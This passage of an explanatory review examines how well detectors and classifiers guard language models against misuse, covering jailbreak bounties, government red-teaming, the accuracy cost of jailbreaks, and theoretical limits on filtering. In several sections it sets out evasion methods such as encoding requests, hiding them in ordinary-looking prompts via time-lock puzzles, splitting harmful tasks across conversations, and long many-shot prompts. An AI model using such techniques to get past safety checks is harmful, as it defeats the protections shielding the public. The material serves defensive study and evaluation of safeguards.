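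The researchers also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training of the answering model | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input detector | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output detectors | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because participants changed the meaning of many questions to get past the detectors. Safety training added little protection here, while the input detector stopped most of the remaining attacks.

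This prototype refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai, so it was impractical for ordinary use. A detector that strict is harder for attackers to get past than a usable one can be.

### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a stricter, week-long public test of a different system, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

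Each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). A strategy that worked on seven questions still needed at least three hours of adjustment for the eighth. A strategy called "universal" in these tests may therefore need more work before it gets an answer to a new question.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could check each answer with the automatic grader, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the detectors unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

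### Four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues later ran bounties on all four of the designs whose computing costs they compared.

| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Finds per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 |
| One detector for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 |
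| Small detector, then large detector | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 |
| Probe, then probe and large detector together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the oldest system passed on all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours. One jailbreak against the single exchange detector passed on all eight, after 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no jailbreak that passed on all eight. For the version with a small and a large detector, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no jailbreak produced answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. This is a weaker result, because a jailbreak could produce half that detail and still pass.

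The final system achieved this while flagging only 0.05% of real traffic, so its result is more relevant to a working service than the 2025 prototype's.

#### Could the differences be chance?

The rates fall from 1.87 to 0.51, but they rest on very few finds. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how often chance alone would produce so few. Suppose that a newer system is no better than the oldest one, and that finds occur independently at the old rate. The expected number in n queries is

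λ = n × 13 / 695,000

and the probability of k finds or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ/k!)

For the single exchange detector, λ is 4.2, and two or fewer finds would occur about one time in five. This treats the old rate as exact, even though it comes from only 13 finds. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates makes chance a more plausible explanation:

| Newer system | Finds expected at the old rate | Actual finds | Chance of so few, old rate exact | Chance of so few, old rate uncertain |
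|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector for the whole exchange | 4.2 | 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 4 |
| Small detector, then large detector | 10.6 | 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 9 |
| Probe, then probe and large detector together | 3.7 | 1 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 7 |

None of the three comparisons is convincing alone. Together, the newer systems had 8 finds in 993,000 queries. The chance of so few at the old rate is about 1 in 22, even allowing for uncertainty in that rate. This is moderate evidence that judging the answer together with the question made the system harder to break. The evidence that the final system is stronger than the version before it is much weaker. At the earlier version's rate, participants would have made 1.7 finds on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none almost half the time.

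The calculation also leaves out other differences between the bounties. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading lists, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted more of the money towards universal jailbreaks. The samples and the larger reward should have helped attackers. Participants also no longer used up credits with each query, which may have encouraged quick, careless attempts and lowered the number of finds per query. The guarded models differed too, although Cunningham and colleagues believe this mattered little because the detectors largely determine how robust the system is.

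Queries are also not independent trials. Participants sent about 114 per hour to the final system, so many were probably small variations on one another, and one skilled person may have made several of the finds. Both possibilities make chance a more plausible explanation than the table suggests.

Discovery times are even harder to compare. The only find against the final system took 30 hours, the longest time to a first find for any of the four systems. But the quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if the systems are equally strong.

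### Jailbreaks that the bounties missed

Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system that uses both a small and a large detector. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had made 569,000 queries without finding an equally detailed jailbreak, which was therefore poor evidence that none existed.

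The same caution applies to the final system. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate of one every 580 hours of work, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. A specialist might also be far faster than the average participant. Bounties can show that an attack takes most people a lot of time, which matters because many would-be attackers will give up, but they can't rule out that an attack exists.

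Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated black-box attack that searches for text to place before a question. With 25 harmful biology prompts, between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's deployed Constitutional Classifier, depending on which of three Claude models answered. The prompt set is small, and the tested system may not exactly match the one used in the bounty. Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating the bounty's lack of universal jailbreaks as a guarantee.

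Anthropic's case for its safeguards allows for some attacks to succeed. In its 2025 safeguards report, the company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available no more than about one day in every five to ten, because it would notice and fix them. In one test, Anthropic retrained a detector on imitations of jailbreaks from the first half of its red-team data. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Producing the new detector took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying it can take days.

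Bounties give people a reason to report the jailbreaks needed for this retraining. Anthropic calculates that a $26,000 reward for 50 hours' work pays $520 an hour. That may attract security researchers, but someone who wants to use a jailbreak to make a weapon has no interest in selling it to the developer.

### What a jailbreak costs in accuracy

An attacker who gets past a detector may still receive a worse answer. Many jailbreaks make the model decode a disguised question or write in an unusual form, which leaves more room for mistakes. Researchers call the resulting loss the *jailbreak tax*:

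loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two jailbreaks that had worked against the oldest detectors, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly, relative losses of 56% and 34%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so under the first jailbreak the model did little better than chance.

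In a small trial described in Anthropic's safeguards report, 24 participants with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience had up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight used only internet search, eight used an unguarded model, and eight used a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The unguarded group produced significantly better plans than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, despite having an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do equally badly.

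Answers from the public challenge suggest a smaller loss. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks earned about 69% of the points that an unguarded model earned, and on one question they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model. Participants usually moved on as soon as an answer passed, so a more patient attacker might have obtained more detail.

#### Stronger models lose less

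Early research suggested that the tax might persist as models improved. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91%, with no reduction in more capable models. Zhu and colleagues later tested 28 jailbreaks on newer models and found that the average loss fell from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. One reason is that stronger models can decode disguised requests that weaker models can't.

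BPJ lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, probably because it leaves the question itself unchanged. Versions of BPJ that were better at evading the detector didn't lower performance any further, so a stricter detector won't necessarily force attackers to accept worse answers.

Even if a jailbreak does reduce a model's performance, dangerous knowledge may remain available. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting still outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks. As models improve, the same percentage loss removes less of the ability that worries developers.

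These figures may understate how much performance a real attacker would lose. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best, but someone who can't check the answers wouldn't know which was best. Losses were larger on benchmarks that required more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a task with many steps. The study also used harmless biology questions, and most of its 28 jailbreaks don't get past current detectors. The loss in performance can still make some attacks less useful, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe.

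### Government tests

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, attack models in cooperation with the models' developers. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, using a publicly known attack. The second model took over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

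The Institute had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, a stricter standard than the half-detail threshold in Anthropic's bounties. The seven hours its experts spent can't be compared directly with the bounty winners' 33 or more, because the people, systems and questions all differed.

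Protection also varied by type of harm within a single model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. His team's methods have also improved along with the defences, so an attack of the same length is stronger than it was two years earlier.

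The Institute attributes the progress mainly to companies' work on safeguards. In a public competition with human attackers, differences in the models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

A later comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI used automated attacks and found a similar spread in cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that in July an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, while the same tools found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost of up to $14,000. An attacker who can choose among these models needs to break only the least protected one that is capable enough for the task.

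## Mathematical arguments about what detection cannot do

A defence that human testers fail to break may still fail against an attack they didn't try. Mathematical proofs can cover untried attacks, and researchers have used them to argue that some misuse will always get past detection. Each proof depends on assumptions about the detector, the model and the attacker, so it applies to a real service only as far as those assumptions hold there.

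### A message that takes too long to read

Most detectors use far less computation than the model they protect. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones, however the filter is trained.

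The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to set but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the setter multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and publishes n and another number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Without p and q, the only known way to solve the puzzle is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The setter, who knows p and q, can replace the enormous exponent with a much smaller one:

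e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

If p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 55. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The shortcut gives the same answer, because 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 40, and 2^24 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. In a realistic puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t might be a billion. The solver would need a billion squarings, while the setter would need a few thousand multiplications.

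An attacker can encrypt a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key, but the result looks like gibberish. To hide the gibberish, the attacker uses a program that writes ordinary prompts, choosing each word partly by using a stream of random numbers. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, processed to look random, and the program still writes an ordinary prompt, such as a question about gardening. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

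A much faster filter has no time to solve the puzzle. If it could still tell these prompts from ordinary ones, it would also be a quick way to tell a puzzle from random numbers, which the cryptographic assumptions rule out. For these prompts, therefore,

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + ε

where ε is tiny. A filter that flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts would catch about 0.1% of the attacks.

The premises match deployed systems unevenly:

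| Premise | Deployed systems |
|---|---|
| The detector uses much less computation than the model | Usually true, since even Llama Guard 4 is much smaller than the leading models |
| The detector can't see the model's internals | True of separate guard models, false of probes |
| The detector reads only the prompt | False where a detector also judges the answer |
| The model finds and obeys messages hidden in this way | Not how ordinary models work, though many can decode simple ciphers |

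The last premise is the most doubtful. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede in an earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They argue that an outside body which can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every possible model. This is a good argument for their recommendation that regulators get access to a model's internals, but it has less force for a developer guarding a model it trained itself. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says in its summary that such systems "can never be completely safe". That claim is broader than the theorem, which proves only that the gap exists for some models.

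A developer could also use a detector as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues ask who would then align the detector, and why anyone would still need the untrusted model. A second model can still be worthwhile against misuse, because it only has to judge requests and an attacker has to fool both models. Ball and colleagues also prove a version of their result that holds however much computation the filter uses, within realistic limits, but it requires the attacker and the model to share a secret. This is a danger if someone has tampered with the model, but not in an ordinary jailbreak.

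#### Filters that read the answer

Another of their theorems covers filters that see both the prompt and the answer, including filters that use more computation than the model. It assumes that determining whether an answer is harmful takes longer than any practical filter can run. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding customers with certain characteristics. Instructions for making a nerve agent are easier to recognise, so the theorem is less relevant to them.

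#### What the experiments add

Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. About 34% got past Llama Guard 2, and simple encodings raised this to between 66% and 88%. These results suggest that filters miss disguised prompts that a capable model can read. But unlike the prompts in the theorem, which look ordinary, encoded text looks odd, so a service could block all of it, though this would inconvenience some honest users. And Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion weights, was larger than two of the three models it guarded in the unencoded test, so a shortage of computation can't explain its failures there.

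### Judging a text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. For programs, it cites Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a program might run a calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. A filter can't determine whether this program is harmful without determining whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every program.

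As Glukhov and colleagues note, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have limited memory. A filter can also block any program it can't classify. The theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program, but a filter can still be right about most of them. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which still catches a great deal of malware.

Their other proof concerns answers in code and holds even for texts of limited length. It assumes that:

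- the model can apply any reversible code the user specifies
- the user may be able to decode the answer, but the filter doesn't know the code
- a harmful answer in code still counts as harmful
- the filter sees only the answer.

Such a filter must permit every answer or none. Suppose it permits text A and forbids text B. Some code turns B into A, so whenever the filter receives A, the text could be an encoded version of B. The filter must therefore forbid A, and the same reasoning applies to every other permitted text.

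Developers can avoid this result by also giving the detector the prompt, where the user normally has to explain the code. Anthropic's exchange classifier does this. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such detectors, and that they didn't consider detectors that use a model's internals. In practice, an attacker who doesn't know the answer in advance also needs a code that works for any text, and the output of simple codes looks scrambled. But models now follow complicated encoding instructions more reliably than they did in 2023, particularly when they can run programs.

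### Harmful wholes made from permitted parts

Even a filter that judged every message correctly could miss a harmful task that an attacker has split up. Glukhov and colleagues represent a harmful text as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where the e's are permitted parts and S is the way they fit together. If the attacker knows S and requests each part in a separate conversation, the filter never sees w. These conditions are realistic for many services, since the attack needs neither a specially built model nor a coded answer.

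An attacker could assemble any text by requesting individual letters, but would learn nothing from it, because they would have to know the text already to know which letters to request. Glukhov and colleagues also show that a filter that permits just two different answers could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 2,000-character text would take 16,000 conversations, which a service that monitors accounts would probably notice.

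#### Measuring what the parts reveal

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the gain by how much more strongly the attacker comes to believe the right answer to a harmful question:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

If an attacker's confidence in the correct answer rises from 25% to 75%, the leakage is 0.75 × log 3, or about 0.82. They then prove that if a defence limits the leakage from each reply to ε, the total from k replies is at most

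kε + D

where D depends on how the replies relate to one another and can be zero. This is an upper limit, so an attacker may learn much less, but a developer who wants a guarantee has to plan for it. With D at zero, keeping the total below 0.5 over 100 questions means allowing each reply to leak at most 0.005.

One defence that meets such a limit sends the model's answer only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. The probability of sending the answer is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. If that maximum is 0.5, the service answers one question in 100, and an honest user gets 1% of the usual benefit.

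A more selective defence could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every defence with this guarantee limits what honest users can learn. The limit mostly affects people with legitimate questions about the dangerous subject, such as chemists and security researchers. The same conflict between preventing misuse and helping honest users arose in the split programming tasks that Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested.

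Glukhov and colleagues also tried the attack on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, with Llama Guard 3 checking both prompts and answers. With one of the two attacking models, average leakage in biology was 0.95 for split questions and 0.43 for the jailbreak PAIR. Split questions triggered the filter 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR. An output filter can catch the forbidden answer that a jailbreak has to produce, but split questions don't need such an answer. Choosing the right option in a test is much easier than completing a weapons project, so these figures don't measure how much the attack would help someone in practice.

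Linking requests from the same account weakens the premise that conversations are separate, but attackers can also spread their questions over several companies' models.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Safety training makes harmful answers less probable. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain conditions, a long enough prompt can reverse this. They treat the model as a mixture:

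P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ produces bad behaviour, P₊ produces good behaviour, and α is the share of P₋ in the mixture before any prompt. Training can make α very small, but the proof requires it to stay above zero. The proof also requires that P₋ keeps producing bad behaviour whatever the prompt, and that its text remains distinguishable from that of P₊. β measures this difference by taking each new sentence from P₋ and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊.

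The proof resembles a detective's reasoning. Each sentence in the style of P₋ is evidence that the rest of the text comes from P₋ too. After n such sentences, the odds are typically at least

α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

However small α is, the exponential eventually outgrows it. The number of sentences that guarantees success is

n = (1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of P₋. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, n is about 4.9. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer raises n only to about 6.3.

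Other common precautions also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without preventing the attack. A protective system prompt increases the required length roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating 100 answers and picking the best-behaved one adds about one sentence when β is 5. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text because the model's refusals count as evidence for P₊.

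Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute for P₋. Text from the copy made the original model behave badly after roughly three sentences, close to their estimate. However, nobody can extract the real P₋ from a model, and the tests concerned attitudes such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are a different kind of behaviour from giving accurate help with a weapon. *Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from different statistical assumptions, arguing that a model trained on harmful material can still reproduce it after safety training.

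#### Whether training can change the result

Training can affect how a model responds to a long prompt as well as how it behaves without one. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) studied attacks that fill the prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning made these attacks harder to start but didn't reduce the effect of each added example. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and attacks followed by proper replies.

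After 48 examples of an assistant insulting users, the original model replied appropriately 3–4% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 97–100% of the time. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. After fine-tuning, longer prompts did not make the bad reply more probable on three of the four test sets, but they still did on the fourth. There, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack might work at about 256 examples, four times what the model's 8,192-token limit allowed. Many newer models accept much longer prompts. The theorem still holds, but training of this kind may remove one of its conditions, at least over the lengths tested.

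Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model while it answers. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) gives this some support. As the prompt grew longer, protective instructions at the start eventually did worse than no instructions, while changes to the activations at every token kept working.

The theorem also covers only the answering model. A separate detector can block a prompt full of bad behaviour or the harmful answer that follows, so the theorem doesn't describe a service that has one. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that rare harmful answers would still get past a filter with limited computation. In their tests, the measured rate of harm fell as the filters made more queries but levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence, because they identified harm mainly by keywords, which can count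 safe answers as harmful. Those errors alone could keep the measured rate above zero.

### Whether an attacker can find the gap

A proof that an attack exists doesn't establish how much effort it takes to find, or how much less accurate the model's answers become when it is jailbroken (the "jailbreak tax"). But even a gap that nobody has found is a problem for a developer who wants a guarantee.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies how hard it is to rule out such gaps, without relying on cryptography. If a prompt makes a model leak forbidden content, anyone can confirm this by running it. Proving that no prompt does so is much harder. Unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong, some safe models have no short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly. Proving safety is practical for certain simplified models,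 but two layers that each combine information from the whole prompt are enough to make it hard again.

If a fast program can recognise every leak, the developer can avoid this problem by running it on each answer and replacing any leak with a safe message. This gives a guarantee without analysing the model. Such a program is easy to write for a fixed password that the model can only output unchanged. For dangerous chemistry, the program would be a trained detector, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as the detector.

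Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited test can miss. They planted secrets in models and ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each one. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would have found no leak in about 41% of those cases. Skilled attackers search more cleverly than random testing does, but they also face far more than 4,096 possible prompts.

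## Records from deployed systems

Real users send requests that no tester or theorist thought of, so developers can use a live service to test a detector on material that benchmarks lack. However, nobody has labelled this material. A developer can count the conversations the detector flags and have people read some of them, but does not know how many harmful conversations it missed.

### Flag rates on live traffic

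Anthropic has measured two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic. The first usable version raised the refusal rate on claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for the newer version, which combines a probe with a large detector. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, these rates would mean 38,000 extra refusals with the old version and 5,000 flags with the new one.

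The 0.05% comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the detector scored live traffic but didn't affect what users received. This protects users from an untested detector, but it doesn't show how they would react to being blocked. Someone whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it and trigger the detector again. The traffic and the answering models had probably also changed between the two measurements, so the comparison is only approximate.

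Neither figure is a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful. If a detector flags 0.05% of traffic, its false alarms and the misuse it catches together make up that 0.05%, so neither can exceed it. If misuse is rare, most of the flags could still be false.

The 0.05% flag rate is impressive only alongside the same system's strong result in the bounty, because a detector that misses nearly everything would also have a low flag rate. All these figures come from Anthropic. Comparable live rates from OpenAI or Google would help show how much Anthropic's figures depend on who uses Claude.

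### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to build a detector for nuclear weapons misuse. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy, and Anthropic built the detector from that list.

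Testing the detector was awkward because the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they generated hundreds of synthetic prompts from examples the NNSA supplied. The NNSA checked the detector's scores against the expected labels, Anthropic refined the detector, and they repeated the cycle.

The detector caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures reveal the make-up of the test. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, and every error was a missed harmful prompt, then

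0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

Only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, which would be about 80 in a set of 300. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of nearly 4%. The test was much better at measuring missed cases than false alarms.

The detector produced false alarms once it was monitoring a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic calls real traffic "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic prompts, which had been clear examples of what the detector should or should not flag.

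Anthropic corrected these errors with a further system that summarises many flagged conversations together. With that wider context, the system identified them as harmless discussion of current events. Grouping similar requests had raised false alarms in the experiments of Sabolić and colleagues, but their defence blocked whole clusters automatically, while Anthropic's system reviewed the group before classifying it.

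The detector also flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red team, which didn't know it was running. Blind testing is a strength, but this test was also easy because the testers had no reason to try to avoid detection. Anthropic says that the detector performs well on live traffic but gives no live detection rate.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic describes its live detectors as Claude models that are either prompted or specially fine-tuned. Self-assessment, which Anthropic has used since June 2026 and made public in October, is one of the prompted detectors.

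After Claude answers, software adds a short instruction asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation, and Claude fills in a brief assessment. Zhang and colleagues explain that this takes little extra compute because the model has already stored intermediate results for the conversation in a KV cache. It only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens, while a separate detector would have to process the conversation from the beginning.

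This procedure requires no extra training, although Claude's general safety training presumably affects its verdicts. A more capable model can apparently do the task on request, whereas the much weaker models in the Self-Guard experiments needed fine-tuning before they would add a tag at all.

#### What the 78% measures

The agreement figures given earlier, 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, come from Claude Fable 5. The stronger classifier used for comparison was itself a prompted model, so the test had no independent record of what was harmful.

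In an invented example, the stronger classifier flags 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 624 (78%) of those 800. Self-assessment might also catch none, some or all of the 200 that the classifier missed, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

The false-positive rate has a similar problem if the same classifier decided which flags were false. A conversation that Claude rightly flagged and the classifier missed would then count as a false positive. Such cases may well exist, because Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They have also used its findings to improve their other classifiers.

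#### Asking a deceived model

An obvious objection to self-assessment is that the judge is the same model the attacker has just fooled. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that small moderation models understand less but are isolated from the jailbreak that fooled the main model. That isolation is only partial, since a detector that reads the conversation also reads the jailbreak, but a prompt tuned to one model isn't necessarily tuned to another.

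Experiments on open models suggest that the objection holds for only some jailbreaks. Ding, Kuang and colleagues found that a model asked to judge a request can often recognise that it is harmful, even when the model would answer it. Self-assessment should do well in such cases. It should do worse against attacks like CodeAttack, which left Llama-3.1-8B with little sign that the request was harmful. The 78% is an average over all flagged conversations, so it can't show how Claude does on the ones where a jailbreak has succeeded.

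Anthropic replies that self-assessment is one of several layers, and O'Shei also expects companies to keep independent checks alongside it. This arrangement makes sense as long as the other layers don't rely on Claude's self-assessment. For example, if Anthropic used Claude's assessments as training labels for its other detectors, those detectors could inherit Claude's blind spots and miss the same abuse.

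### Claude Fable 5

The release of Claude Fable 5 tested whether detectors could make an otherwise dangerous model fit for public use. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos to the general public because it was so good at hacking. Fable 5 was released on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says it uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

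Fable's detectors cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When they flag a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had tested the detectors extensively against jailbreaks before launch.

Rerouting makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Anthropic could therefore use stricter detectors than if every flag led to a refusal. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions would be unaffected. A session contains many exchanges, so this figure can't be compared directly with a flag rate of 0.05% per exchange. If each of 50 exchanges had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 2.5% of sessions would have at least one flag.

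#### A jailbreak claim and a new classifier

Within 48 hours of the launch, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model. Such claims can range from a single rude answer to reliable help with attacks, and developers have no agreed way to grade them.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores on four questions:

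- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find the technique?

Under the first question, severity depends on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

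In July Anthropic introduced a new classifier that it said blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is consistent with the experiments on rapid retraining, where detectors quickly learned to stop attacks they had seen. Neither result shows how well these systems handle new techniques.

#### Where the boundary lies

Anthropic has also described what Fable's cybersecurity detectors are meant to block. They sort requests into four categories:

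| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

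The blocks in the last two rows are partly deliberate. Anthropic calls them a *safety margin*, meaning that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, in effect lowering the detectors' threshold.

One high-risk use is finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. As those models improve, requests that Anthropic once wanted to block will become acceptable by its own definition. A detector trained before then would raise false alarms, so it would need new labels.

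#### Loosening and holding back

Anthropic has since relaxed some of these restrictions, cutting Fable's biology blocks by about 85% in August. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic considered most of the earlier blocks unnecessary, but the percentage doesn't measure how many harmful requests now get through.

Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 5 lighter protection. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe backed by a second trained model, similar to the system Cunningham and colleagues tested. The checks cover everything Opus 5 reads, including files and search results. Cybersecurity flags send users to Opus 4.8 less often than on Fable 5. Biology questions never do, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology. The safeguards are stricter for models that could do more harm if the detectors failed.

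On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Vetting applicants helps when the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose.

Three weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic has a commercial interest in releasing models, so this is fairly strong evidence that it doesn't think its present detectors are good enough for the next one. It isn't evidence that they failed on Fable, because missed misuse can do more harm with a more capable model, and a detector that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor.

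### Campaigns spread over conversations and accounts

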